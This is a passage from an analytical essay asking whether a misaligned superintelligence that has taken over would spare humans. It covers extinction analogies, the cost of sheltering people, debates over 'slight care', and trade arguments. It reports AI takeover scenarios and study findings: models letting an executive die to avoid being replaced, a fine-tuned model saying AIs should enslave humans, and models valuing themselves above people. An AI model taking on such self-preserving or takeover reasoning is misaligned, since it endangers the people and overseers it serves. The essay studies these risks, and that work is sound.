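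Those hunters mostly wanted otters and foxes. The islands were a convenient stop on the way to Alaska, and one sea cow could feed a crew for weeks. The last report of a killing dates from 1768, 27 years after the discovery. Samuel Turvey and Claire Risley calculated in 2006 that hunters had been killing sea cows at more than seven times the rate the population could sustain. Another theory is that killing the otters also harmed the sea cows, because otters eat sea urchins, and sea urchins eat the kelp that sea cows fed on.

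In both accounts the sea cows died because of a trade in something else. Their remoteness had protected them, perhaps for thousands of years, until people had a reason to pass by. If an AI needed a remote island as a landing site or for its metal, the people there would be in much the same position.

### Why humans might do better than the sea cow

Most species have survived us so far. In July 2026 the Red List had 91,517 species, just over half of those assessed, in its lowest-risk category. Even allowing for unrecorded extinctions, a species picked at random had a very good chance of surviving the past 500 years of human expansion.

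Humans are also unusually hard to kill off. Species that die out tend to live in one place and depend on one kind of food or one water temperature, as the thermal snail did. Rats, crows and other generalists have done well alongside humans. There are more than eight billion humans, and people lived in the Arctic, in deserts and on high plateaus long before they had modern technology.

On the other hand, we are large and breed slowly, and large animals have fared much worse than small ones. About half of all species of megafauna (land animals heavier than about 45 kilograms) died out during the tens of thousands of years in which humans spread around the world. Researchers still argue about how much hunting and climate each contributed. Mammoths died out even though they had lived across three continents, so a wide range doesn't guarantee survival.

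People have also saved some species on purpose. Hunters had wiped out the Arabian oryx in the wild by the 1970s, but zoos and governments bred captive animals and released them. More than 1,200 adults now live in the wild, according to Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. The sei whale has increased from about 15,000 adults in the mid-1970s to about 45,000. That is still 50 to 70 per cent below its numbers in 1956, according to Infobae's *Los moluscos de agua dulce en peligro* (2026). The numbat, another Australian marsupial, has recovered from about 300 animals to between 2,000 and 3,000, but it lives on 0.04 per cent of its original range.

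These successes are evidence about slight care rather than indifference, because some people wanted oryx to exist and were willing to pay for it. Whether an AI would want the same for people depends on its goals. For the claim that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone, the rescued species should count as extinctions, because indifferent humans would have let them die out.

People also keep many species alive without meaning to, because human industry still depends on the biosphere. Farmers need soil, rain and pollinating insects, and everyone needs breathable air and drinking water, so there is a limit to how much people can damage their surroundings without hurting themselves. Humans are a poor model for an AI in this respect, and the difference is worrying, because machines need none of these things and would not face the same limit.

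### Why the record may be too mild

People want roughly the temperatures, air and rainfall that rats, oaks and most other land species evolved with, so even when they take over a place, they usually leave it fit for some kind of life. An AI would have no such reason to keep a place fit for life.

Human technology has also been weak by the standards of a superintelligence. People farm about half of the world's habitable land and use only the surface of most of the ocean. Their energy use equals about 1/6,000 of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Nobody can yet cover a continent with machinery or shade the Sun. Humans have left many places alone because they had no profitable way to use them, not because they chose to spare what lived there. When that changes, the species there are suddenly at risk. Of 201 assessed mollusc species that live only around hot springs on the deep sea floor, 125 are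 now threatened, mainly because companies plan to mine there.

The species-area formula gives an idea of how much this matters. Humans are somewhere in the upper rows of the table, where most species survive. An AI that kept expanding would move down to the last row, where none do. So the low rate of extinction so far isn't good evidence about the end of such an expansion. It is much better evidence about the early stages, when an AI would have taken some of the land and barely touched the rest.

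### Horses, ants and colonised peoples

Horses are another comparison people often make, because machines replaced them. The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at more than 25 million around 1920 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Nobody set out to get rid of them, but owners sold many for slaughter and breeders stopped producing new ones. Most of the horses that remain are kept because people enjoy riding or looking at them, which is again a kind of care.

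The comparison with horses is a reason to doubt that being useful will keep people safe for good. It is less convincing about extinction, because horses depended on humans to breed and feed them, whereas people in a remote valley can have children without an AI's help. Wild horses are a closer match. Przewalski's horse, which people in Mongolia never tamed, lost its pastures to livestock and disappeared from the wild in the 1960s. All those alive today descend from about a dozen animals, most of which were kept in zoos.

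Writers use ants and the insects that drivers hit on freeways to illustrate indifference. People have killed vast numbers of ants for thousands of years, with hardly any effect on the total. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or more than two million for every person.

If humans were to an AI what ants are to us, then, most of us might survive. Unfortunately we aren't much like ants in the ways that matter here. A colony can live in a crack in the pavement, eat crumbs and replace its losses in weeks. At today's average, it takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland to feed one person. We would need an AI to leave a great deal of good land, water and sunlight unused, and ants need only the gaps. They would also die if someone paved the whole planet and blocked out the Sun. (Whether ants could be worth trading with is another matter.)

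The displacement of peoples by colonisers is the only one of these comparisons with human victims. When Europeans began to fish and settle on the coast of Newfoundland, the Beothuk, who may have numbered about a thousand, mostly avoided them and moved inland. That cut them off from the salmon, seals and seabirds they lived on. Hunger, tuberculosis and attacks by settlers killed most of them, and the last known Beothuk, Shanawdithit, died in 1829. Some Mi'kmaq, whose ancestors lived near the Beothuk, say they are partly descended from them. Many of the settlers presumably wanted the fishing grounds and gave little thought to who else needed them.

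The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and had a law against killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived by ship, killed hundreds of them and enslaved the rest. About 100 of the roughly 1,700 Moriori were still alive in 1870. They had threatened nobody and lived in one of the most remote inhabited places on Earth. But their conquerors killed them deliberately rather than through neglect.

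Most colonised peoples have living descendants, even in the Americas, where the population fell by about 90 per cent after 1492. This offers little reassurance about an indifferent AI, because colonisers, though often cruel, were rarely indifferent in the relevant sense. They wanted workers, converts and wives, some objected to the killing, and they could live only where other humans could live too. An indifferent AI might share none of these limits. The history is stronger evidence that people can lose everything to newcomers who merely want their land than it is about whether all of them would die.

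### From extinctions to probabilities

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff uses reference-class forecasting to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) far beyond human ability causes human extinction. This method estimates how likely something is from how often it happened in similar past cases. One of his reference classes is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those before it. He uses the share of other species that then died out as an estimate of our own chance of dying out.

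If arguments about intelligence and resources are right, he reasons, they should hold for intelligent animals as well as for machines, so the fossil record is a kind of test. But humans are the only such species known to have caused widespread extinctions. Seven other species of great ape have not, as far as he knows, and neither have the remaining primates. He therefore also divides the human figures by eight, for the great apes, and by 450, for the primates:

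| Share of species lost | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna after humans arrived | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals after humans arrived | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Counting genera of megafauna instead of species raises the human figure to 67 per cent. He adds invasive mammals, on the grounds that they too bring sudden new abilities to a place. A newly introduced predator raised a given island bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while a newly introduced plant-eater didn't raise it.

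He then considers how fast an AGI would act. He gives half the weight to the idea that it would be as slow as a biological species, which makes the risk estimated from human-caused extinctions practically zero within 50 years. He gives the other half to the idea that speed depends on the amount of computation, in which case 50 years would be enough for an AGI to do all the damage humans have done. The weighted average for this reference class is about 7 per cent over 50 years in one part of his document and about 8 per cent in another.

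Other reference classes give lower estimates. The class of familiar threats to humanity, such as asteroids and pandemics, gives about 0.005 per cent over 50 years. His average across all the classes is between 0.03 and 4 per cent for extinction by 2070, depending on how he averages. His estimate of the share of human resources that AGI would control is much higher, at 16 to 26 per cent. He calls the exercise rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final word.

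I would not put much weight on the exact figures, and neither does he.

Dividing by 450 instead of eight changes the result by a factor of 56, and nothing about AI determines which divisor is right. All the large figures also come from a single species, so they represent only one case, however many rows the table has.

The division is harder to justify for the conditional claim than for a general forecast. It makes sense when one doesn't know whether a new intelligent being will dominate others. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. But the conditional claim assumes that the AI already holds effectively all power, and humans are the only primate that comes close to that, so the undivided column is the relevant one.

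Even that column doesn't measure the chance that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone. If half of the megafauna died out, that doesn't mean each species had a 50 per cent chance of extinction, because some were far more vulnerable than others, and humans are not a random large mammal. The 50-year limit also leaves out most of the time that "eventually" covers. And the figures between 16 and 67 per cent describe what humans did while they held only part of the planet, protected some animals on purpose, and needed the same air and water as the animals they wiped out.

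## What would it cost to spare people, and would an AI care enough to pay?

The Arabian oryx survives because some people wanted it to and paid for zoos and wardens. A superintelligence could save humanity with a far smaller share of its resources. Researchers roughly agree that the share would be tiny, but they disagree sharply about whether an AI would want to give it up.

### Light, food and shelter

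The cost of sunlight is the easiest to work out. By the time the Sun's light reaches Earth it has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is the distance between them, and Earth blocks a disc of radius *R*. Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 km / 299 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

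Most of that light falls on ocean, desert and cloud, and people could live on much less. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. But growing food takes far more energy than the food contains. Growing crops under lamps would take roughly 10 kilowatts a person, or 80 terawatts (TW) for everyone. That is four times as much energy as humanity uses today, but only one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. Once the AI had a complete Dyson swarm, it could feed everyone in sealed habitats with about 1/2,000 of the energy it would give up by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight.

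These are shares of a single star, and an AI that could build a Dyson swarm could probably reach others. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomical survey, estimates that radio signals sent from Earth now will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Greenblatt says in the comments under his notes for Redwood Research that a patient AI would lose almost nothing by giving people a whole star a few decades after a takeover. He thinks the AI's main loss from keeping people alive would be time at the start.

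### The price of a month's delay

Time matters because space is expanding. Every year some distant galaxies pass out of reach for good, so an AI that sets out later can colonise fewer galaxies.

Greenblatt thinks an AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters for people, pause anything that would kill them while it moved them in, and then resume. He expects this to delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. He thinks keeping Earth livable by doing more of the expansion in space would cause a longer delay, but still less than three years and probably less than one. Christiano had earlier guessed that keeping Earth just livable enough for people to survive would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. If AI advances as fast as MIRI expects, which he finds implausible, he thinks the delay should be only hours or days.

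Greenblatt doesn't show how he gets to a month, but a rough calculation supports him. Suppose the AI's industry doubles once a year and the AI permanently hands over a fraction *f* of its power plants to run the shelters. It then falls behind by

delay = log₂(1 / (1 − f)) years

The shelters need 80 TW. If industry has reached 1,400 TW, about 70 times today's energy use, the shelters would take 5.7 per cent of its power and delay the AI by a month. At 6,000 TW, which would take solar panels on all of Earth's land, the delay would be a week. The longer the AI waits, the smaller the share of power the shelters take, but people have to stay alive until it builds them. At 1,400 TW the panels would cover about a quarter of the land, so most people could probably still be fed. The calculation leaves out building materials and the difficulty of moving eight billion people, some of whom would resist.

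A delay at this stage doesn't grow. If the AI loses a month while its industry is small, everything it does afterwards is also delayed by a month, including the launch of its last space probe.

How much a month's delay would lose depends on how fast galaxies move out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. His later paper, *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), provides the figures to check this. A light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting shrinks that radius by one light year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is 3 / 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Slower probes would reach fewer galaxies, but if they maintained their speed, they would lose the same share for each year of waiting.

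| What the AI does | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps Earth livable, at Greenblatt's upper limit | 3 years | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| Keeps Earth livable, more likely | 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| Moves people into shelters | 1 month | 1 in 66 billion |
| Keeps only digital copies | 2 days | 1 in 1 trillion |

Greenblatt's claim that all of this would probably use less than a billionth of long-run resources therefore holds up, since losing a billionth would take more than five years of delay. The trillionth in the last row is his own estimate, and the two days follow from it. He is not firm about that estimate, since he also says that scanning everyone's brain might take about as long as moving everyone into shelters. If so, the AI would save little by copying people instead of sheltering them.

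The same loss is large in absolute terms. One part in 66 billion of 2 × 10²¹ stars is 30 billion stars, or nearly four for every person alive.

These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology being right. Ord warns that if the expansion of space is not accelerating, the limits he describes may not apply, and a patient AI might then lose even less by waiting. The figures also depend on the AI being patient. If it discounted the future by 1 per cent a year, a month's delay would reduce its expected gains by about 0.08 per cent, some 55 million times the figure in the table. Greenblatt accepts that slight care might not save people from an impatient AI, though he thinks such an AI would have less reason to take over. An AI racing against rivals could also lose a lot from a month's delay.

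### Why a low price is not enough

None of this would help if the AI were strictly indifferent, because it would have no reason to give up any resources to spare people. It would not build shelters, whether that meant giving up 30 billion stars, a single star or one second of sunlight.

Yudkowsky uses the 800 gigawatts to argue that the solar system would not have to be large for people to be spared if someone could make an AI care whether they lived. A small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth would be enough to keep everyone alive.

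Some readers thought Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault proved less than he wanted. One put Arnault's charitable giving at about $100 million, which is 0.06 per cent of the fortune Yudkowsky mentions and far more than one part in two billion. Others observed that humanity would be asking to keep something it already had, and that the AI would have to spare only one Earth, whereas Arnault could not send $77 to everyone who might ask. These are fair points about Arnault, who, like most people, cares at least a little about strangers. They show that even slight concern for humans would be enough for an AI to spare them, but not that an AI would have that concern.

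### The case for slight care

Christiano made the best-known case that an AI might care enough to spare people in a 2023 discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He began by comparing a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, with what people spend on things they barely care about. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, not killing strangers, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. By the same measure, a month's delay would correspond to less than $2,000 a year for the whole world.

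He also argued that minds acquire their preferences through a messy process. If an AI came out of training with one simple goal, that goal might not involve people, but if it came out with many small motives, some might well concern the civilisation that built it and dealt with it throughout training. Suppose it had a trillion equally weighted motives, each with an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of being kindness to weaker beings. The chance of at least one such motive would be 63 per cent, and a trillionth of the AI's resources would then go to kindness. Real motives would not be independent, since a single training process produces them all, but the example shows why he thinks someone would need a lot of confidence to say that an AI would have *no* such motive. He could imagine putting the chance of slight care as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

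Christiano estimates that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed closely, would devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. One objection is that expecting AIs to be kind because humans are is like expecting them to enjoy music because humans do. Christiano replied that any species that built an AI would ask whether it would be kind, so we did not choose the question because of a trait peculiar to humans.

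Another objection is that evolution made our ancestors kind before they were clever enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano found this more persuasive. But he thought training would remove kindness only if being kind lowered the AI's scores, and developers mostly reward AIs for treating people well. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a system can also earn those rewards by working out what its trainers want to see.

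Greenblatt's version, from 2025, relies less on general benevolence than on respect for the wishes of beings who already exist. He thinks an AI could easily pick up a little of this respect even if its developers did only as much safety work as was good for business. He later put the chance that an AI would intrinsically care enough at about 35 per cent, not counting any incentives from outsiders. Several commenters thought he was assuming the hardest part. One argued that if this kind of respect came so naturally, the problem of giving AI the right goals would be nearly solved, since developers would only have to strengthen it. But a weak motive may be much easier to produce than a dominant one, just as people can be mildly concerned about insects even though no one knows how to make insects their main concern.

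Greenblatt also grants that an AI might care slightly about people and still not act on it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even sincere ones, because each takes time and attention that could go elsewhere. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, but he isn't sure.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, doubts that an AI's concern for existing people would last. He compares it to people's past concern for gods who lived in the sky. Their descendants' concern faded or moved elsewhere because they came to think the idea didn't describe anything real, not because they decided to be cruel to the gods. After much more thought than any human could give the matter, an AI might conclude that "existing people" was a poor description of what it cared about, and come to prefer beings it could create from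 scratch.

Christiano thought most people would reject the human version of this argument, and would not give up nearly all their concern for living creatures just because they had longer to think. He may well be right about humans. People, unlike gods, also exist and can object. But nobody knows what an AI would conclude after that much reflection, and even a small chance of a large change in its values weakens confidence that it would care even slightly about people.

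### Peaches and apples

The commenter who compared humanity to cheap apples disputed a different step in Greenblatt's reasoning, the inference that an AI that slightly prefers a world with people in it would spend a small share of its resources on them.

Suppose a shopper has $100 to spend on peaches and apples, which cost a dollar each. The shopper gets $5 worth of enjoyment from each peach and five cents' worth from each apple. A hundred peaches give $500 of enjoyment, and swapping one of them for an apple lowers that by $4.95. So although the shopper likes apples 1 per cent as much as peaches, they buy only peaches, and would do the same with a million dollars.

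The result changes if the shopper enjoys each additional peach less. Say the first is worth $5, the second $2.50, and the *n*th $5/*n*. The hundredth peach is then worth five cents, the same as a first apple, so a richer shopper will start buying apples. The commenter claims that Greenblatt needs an AI to have diminishing returns like these, or a taste for variety, and that he had not said why it would. Even a modest taste for variety might not be enough, because someone whose tenth favourite fruit is apples may be content with the other nine.

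For the AI, the resource is galaxies rather than peaches. By the figures above, and at a hundred billion stars per galaxy, the AI loses about a third of a galaxy if it delays by a month. If it values every galaxy equally, it will shelter people only if it values their survival more than a third of a galaxy put to its favourite use, however many galaxies it has. But if the value it places on *G* galaxies grows like the logarithm of *G*, losing one part in 66 billion lowers that value by about 1/66 billion, again regardless of the total. Even a very faint concern for people can then outweigh the loss.

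Another reader supposed that a person needs 8,000 kilograms of matter to live comfortably, and that a superintelligence could turn that matter into the best computer physics might allow. In one second, that computer could do as much computation as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. The reader concluded that biological humans would not survive. Yet at 8,000 kilograms each, eight billion people would need only about one part in 90 billion of Earth's mass. Whether the AI would see sparing them as a large sacrifice depends on whether it considers the total computation it would give up or the fraction of Earth's matter they would need.

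Greenblatt replied that slight care, as he defined it, didn't depend on diminishing returns or a love of variety. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how all matter ended up arranged would have no reason to favour humans, who happened to be using some of it already. But he doesn't think most minds are like that. He argued that hardly anyone, even among those who try to do the most good overall, would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

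The commenter doubted that agents trained by rewarding success would think in shares, though humans might, as might a mind made up of many factions that bargain with one another. Someone else called it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to scale, since a mind that ignored such large differences would be bad at many other things.

By Greenblatt's definition, an AI that cared slightly about people would spare them, at least if it were patient and had no rivals, but the definition isn't evidence that an AI is likely to care that much. His example of people who would refuse the galaxy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Most of them would refuse because they think killing is wrong, without working out what share of the universe a galaxy is. An AI could also have a rule against killing, even if it valued every galaxy equally. If it had no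 such rule, the commenter is right that a faint liking for people would not be enough.

The commenter also suggested that weak preferences might lose their effect over long plans. An AI that chooses somewhat at random will occasionally pick an option it likes less. With tens of billions of galaxies to decide about, it might pick "a preserved Earth" for one of them by chance. But this becomes much less likely if each decision takes many steps and the AI can reconsider at every one. An option with a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting through each step has only one chance in 10²⁰ of getting through ten. This argument applies to care that shows up only as an occasional whim, and much less to a settled policy of leaving people alone.

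### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that an AI would care slightly about humans in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reject the idea that an AI's values lie on a single scale from bad to good. An AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time is not 95 per cent kind, and it will not necessarily give humanity a respectable share of the future, because it may have behaved well for reasons that stop applying once it has more power.

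Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will pick up a little concern for every idea they come across in training. They suspect that people's apparent tendency to do this is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and life in tribes. They also would not expect such a concern to survive once an AI began to reflect on its values and modify itself.

They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI has millions or billions of small preferences, and that one of them is for free people to get what they want. Its other preferences would interfere with this one. Nature lovers want to preserve nature, but many would, if they could, get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. In a reply to Greenblatt, Soares wrote that even if an AI had weak preferences about humans,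 the people now alive would probably not be the best way to satisfy them. One of Greenblatt's readers compared this to children who want a pet but are happy with a stuffed animal. An AI with a mild liking for human company might settle for something that talked like a person but took fewer resources.

Even without interference, "free people getting what they want" can mean many things. Yudkowsky and Soares describe seven ways an AI might pursue it, which they offer as illustrations and not as forecasts:

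- It grants every wish, and humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for that.
- It keeps people apart so they can't kill each other and then grants their wishes, with which most of them ruin their minds or their lives.
- It builds a small habitable world and satisfies people's cruel desires along with their kind ones.
- It governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
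- It lets people change, but steers them towards something it prefers.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.
- It stores everyone as digital copies, and the first ones to master the simulation rule the rest as dictators.

This is a strong argument that slight care would not give people a *good* future, but a weaker argument that they would die. People are still alive in at least four of the seven cases, though many are miserable and some have changed a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares do say that even a small population of happy captives is unlikely, but unhappy captives would also count as survivors. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI with more or less random motives might keep existing people and warp them into something it liked better. He thought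 the chance of this was at least one in a thousand.

Christiano thinks the target is wider than Soares makes out. If people set out to help a weaker species and it told them it would hate their plan, most of them would try something else, even without a complete theory of what was good for it. Not being killed is also one of the simplest and most widely shared things humans want, so an AI could misunderstand nearly everything else about us and still get that right.

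One commenter tested the limits of such respect by imagining a planet of thinking, feeling beings who love paperclips. Nearly all of them believe the best future is one in which they build a machine to turn the whole planet into paperclips, including themselves and their children. The commenter expected that if humans found this planet, many would demand that someone intervene by force. If so, even beings who care about others will override what those others want when it seems monstrous enough. An AI might see some ordinary human practices as monstrous too.

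The resources an AI would have to use also depend on whom it cares about. If it valued whales and chimpanzees as highly as people, it would have to preserve whole forests and oceans, or build substitutes for them, as well as shelter eight billion people. An AI that only wanted humanity to continue could keep a few thousand people and let the rest die, which would take far fewer resources than any option in the table. This would prevent extinction in the strict sense, but it would not help most remote communities unless the AI happened to choose them.

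### What current models value

Seeing what today's AI systems care about by looking inside them would help settle these questions. Researchers can't do that reliably, but they can study the choices the systems make.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) does this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The researchers ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and look for a set of values that would explain the answers. For *N* units of something, such as *N* lives saved in one country, they fit the curve

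U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where *a* sets how quickly value rises with number and *b* sets where the curve starts. By comparing two curves, they work out an exchange rate. If two countries had the same *a*, for example, and their values of *b* differed by *a* × ln 2, the model would treat two lives in one country as worth one life in the other.

In one study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. If asked directly, it might deny valuing any country's people above another's. The study also reports that some models valued themselves above humans.

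The ranking is disturbing, but it is evidence against strict indifference. A model that prefers saving more lives to saving fewer, even at a strange exchange rate, gives lives some value. The logarithmic curve also resembles the diminishing returns that would let slight care still matter at a cosmic scale. But that may not mean much, because the researchers chose the curve's shape and fitted it to quantities far smaller than a galaxy. The models also had to pick one of two options, so a small quirk of wording could decide a nearly even choice.

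A model's hypothetical choices may not match what it does when it has something to lose. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in invented office scenarios. In the most extreme, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alarm that had gone out. Most of the models did so at least some of the time, leaving him to die. Anthropic said the set-up was extremely contrived, and some of the models may have suspected a test. Even so, whatever value they put on a human life did not always outweigh their other aims. In the terms Christiano and Greenblatt use, this is weak evidence about slight care, because the executive's survival threatened the model directly, whereas an AI would give up much less by sparing people after a takeover.

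*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that people who work on giving AI human values rarely say what values are. Developers usually collect people's preferences between answers, turn them into a numerical reward, and adjust the model until its answers score higher. This produces a system whose answers people prefer, but it does not show why the system gives those answers or whether its reasons would still apply in a situation nothing like its training.

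An optimist can reply that language models learn by imitating human writing, which contains a lot of ordinary decency, and that later training strengthens it. This makes them more likely to care slightly about people than a system that learned only by winning games. But Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour during training is little evidence of how a system with far more options would act, and they seem right about this, since no current model has been able to remake a planet. The studies give some reason to doubt that a superintelligence built from similar systems would be completely indifferent, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would use resources to build shelters.

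### Small motives to do harm

The argument that slight care could save people also implies that slight dislike could kill them. Both Christiano and Greenblatt think hostile motives are less likely than slight care. Spite sometimes helped our ancestors, for instance by making threats believable, but most AI training doesn't reward it. Greenblatt mainly worries that an AI could end up with odd preferences about people specifically, because they feature so heavily in its training. He thinks the AI would probably replace these with less specific preferences after reflection. But reflection could also remove its slight care for people, so this argument doesn't clearly favour survival.

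Researchers have already produced hostile behaviour by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. They didn't tell it to dislike anyone, but afterwards it sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AIs should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind. *Utility Engineering* also found models whose choices ran against the interests of particular individuals. These findings come from answers to questions, and a model may give such answers without any lasting wish to harm anyone, but they show that training can affect a model's attitude to people in ways its developers didn't intend.

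John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, argues that the discussion treats AIs as too rational. When current models defy people, he says, it is usually because they have slipped into a deluded or openly malicious character, and he sees little sign that they have rationally weighed the costs. He imagines a superintelligence whose physics experiment upsets its understanding of the world so badly that it sets out to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. Calculations about galaxies would not help predict what such an AI would do.

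Levin also doubts that an AI would care just enough to leave some survivors. It would have to care enough to take power without exterminating people, even though that might well be harder, but too little to mind killing billions as a side effect. He calls this a "Goldilocks-level" preference. The range of such preferences may be wider than he suggests, since it includes wanting to keep some humans as specimens.

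Some readers of Yudkowsky's post feared that a little care could be worse than none. An AI that wanted people to exist, but wanted the wrong things for them, could keep them alive indefinitely in conditions they would find unbearable. It might also come to care strongly about some distorted version of a human being and not care about actual humans. People on remote islands would not necessarily escape, because an AI that wanted to collect humans would have a reason to search for them.

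## Could trade, usefulness or other powers give an indifferent AI a reason to keep people alive?

An AI that placed no value on human survival might still spare people if they were useful to it, just as a fruit grower with no feelings about bees may keep hives because the bees pollinate the orchard. The fifth premise of the argument for extinction rules this out. That premise would be false if people had something the AI wanted, or if someone more powerful than people would reward the AI for sparing them.

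### What comparative advantage does and does not promise

People who hope to trade with a superintelligence usually appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

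| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia is faster at making both, but its advantage is larger for buns, so it gains by making extra buns and trading them for some of the hot dogs it needs.

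Now suppose Freedonia becomes a million times faster at everything. Its advantage is still larger in buns, so both countries still save time by trading. Sylvania still saves five hours, but Freedonia's saving shrinks from one hour to 3.6 milliseconds. If arranging the swap takes Freedonia longer than that, it will not trade.

The example also accounts only for hours of work. It assumes that the Sylvanians will survive and have somewhere to live, and Yudkowsky's main objection is that a superintelligence need not allow either. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person's work can be traded for something, but not that it will be enough to eat.

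Suppose a robot can do one person's job on a kilowatt of power. An employer who can run the robot will not pay a person more than that power costs. Growing the person's food under lamps takes about 10 kilowatts, so the wage would cover at most about a tenth of the food bill. The employer and the worker would both be better off than without the job, but the worker would still starve.

A worker with a field could eat without buying food, but then the AI would want the field. If Binder's solar film covered the 2,000 square metres of cropland that feed one person, and produced its average output for all land, it would supply about 80 kilowatts, enough to run 80 of these robots. Trading with the person would benefit the AI more than taking the land only if it valued one person's work more than the work of 80 robots. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily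 worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

People might instead live on rent, if the AI accepted that they owned land. Landowners can do this today because courts and police enforce their property rights. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a bargain with people, since they could not punish it for breaking its word. A human tyrant who breaks a bargain has to worry about how other trading partners will react, but an AI that held all the power would have no other trading partners on Earth.

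Having something the AI values highly is also not enough to keep people alive. Yudkowsky imagines selling Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, but he will not pay that much if he can buy the same one for less elsewhere. To earn a living from a superintelligence, people would need a product that it could not make more cheaply itself.

Trade would give an AI the least reason to keep the most isolated people alive. The Sentinelese sell nothing and drive away anyone who approaches. An AI that wanted human workers would have reason to gather them near the work, or to recruit people who already had the skills. If an island's inhabitants produce only what they eat, the AI would value the island only for its land and sunlight.

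### Do powerful species usually leave weaker ones alone?

A more hopeful argument is that powerful creatures with conflicting aims seldom fight to the death. Some cooperate. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone because rodents are easier to catch near the herd. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most ignore each other. On this view, a misaligned AI would probably also cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, since greater ability makes it easier to kill people but also easier to cooperate with them or work around them.

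Being able to kill people easily is not in itself a motive for doing it. The researcher Katja Grace argues that an AI would have more scope to cooperate with us than we have with ants, because it could talk to us. People could find plenty of work for ants, such as cleaning narrow pipes or carrying out surveillance, but they cannot explain the job to them or agree on a wage.

But the count of peaceful relationships is misleading, because most pairs of species need different things. Humans ignore most plankton because they have no other use for the water it lives in. An AI that covered the sea with solar panels, or the Sun with collectors, would be using the same light that plants on Earth need. The better comparison is with species whose habitat people wanted, such as those in rainforests, where supporters of the biological argument accept that human indifference has been very destructive.

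The harm that rivals can do by fighting back also explains much of the restraint in these examples. Criminal gangs and rival companies often share a market because a fight to the finish would hurt the winner too. An AI that already held effectively all power would not face that harm, especially not from an isolated group of a few dozen people with bows.

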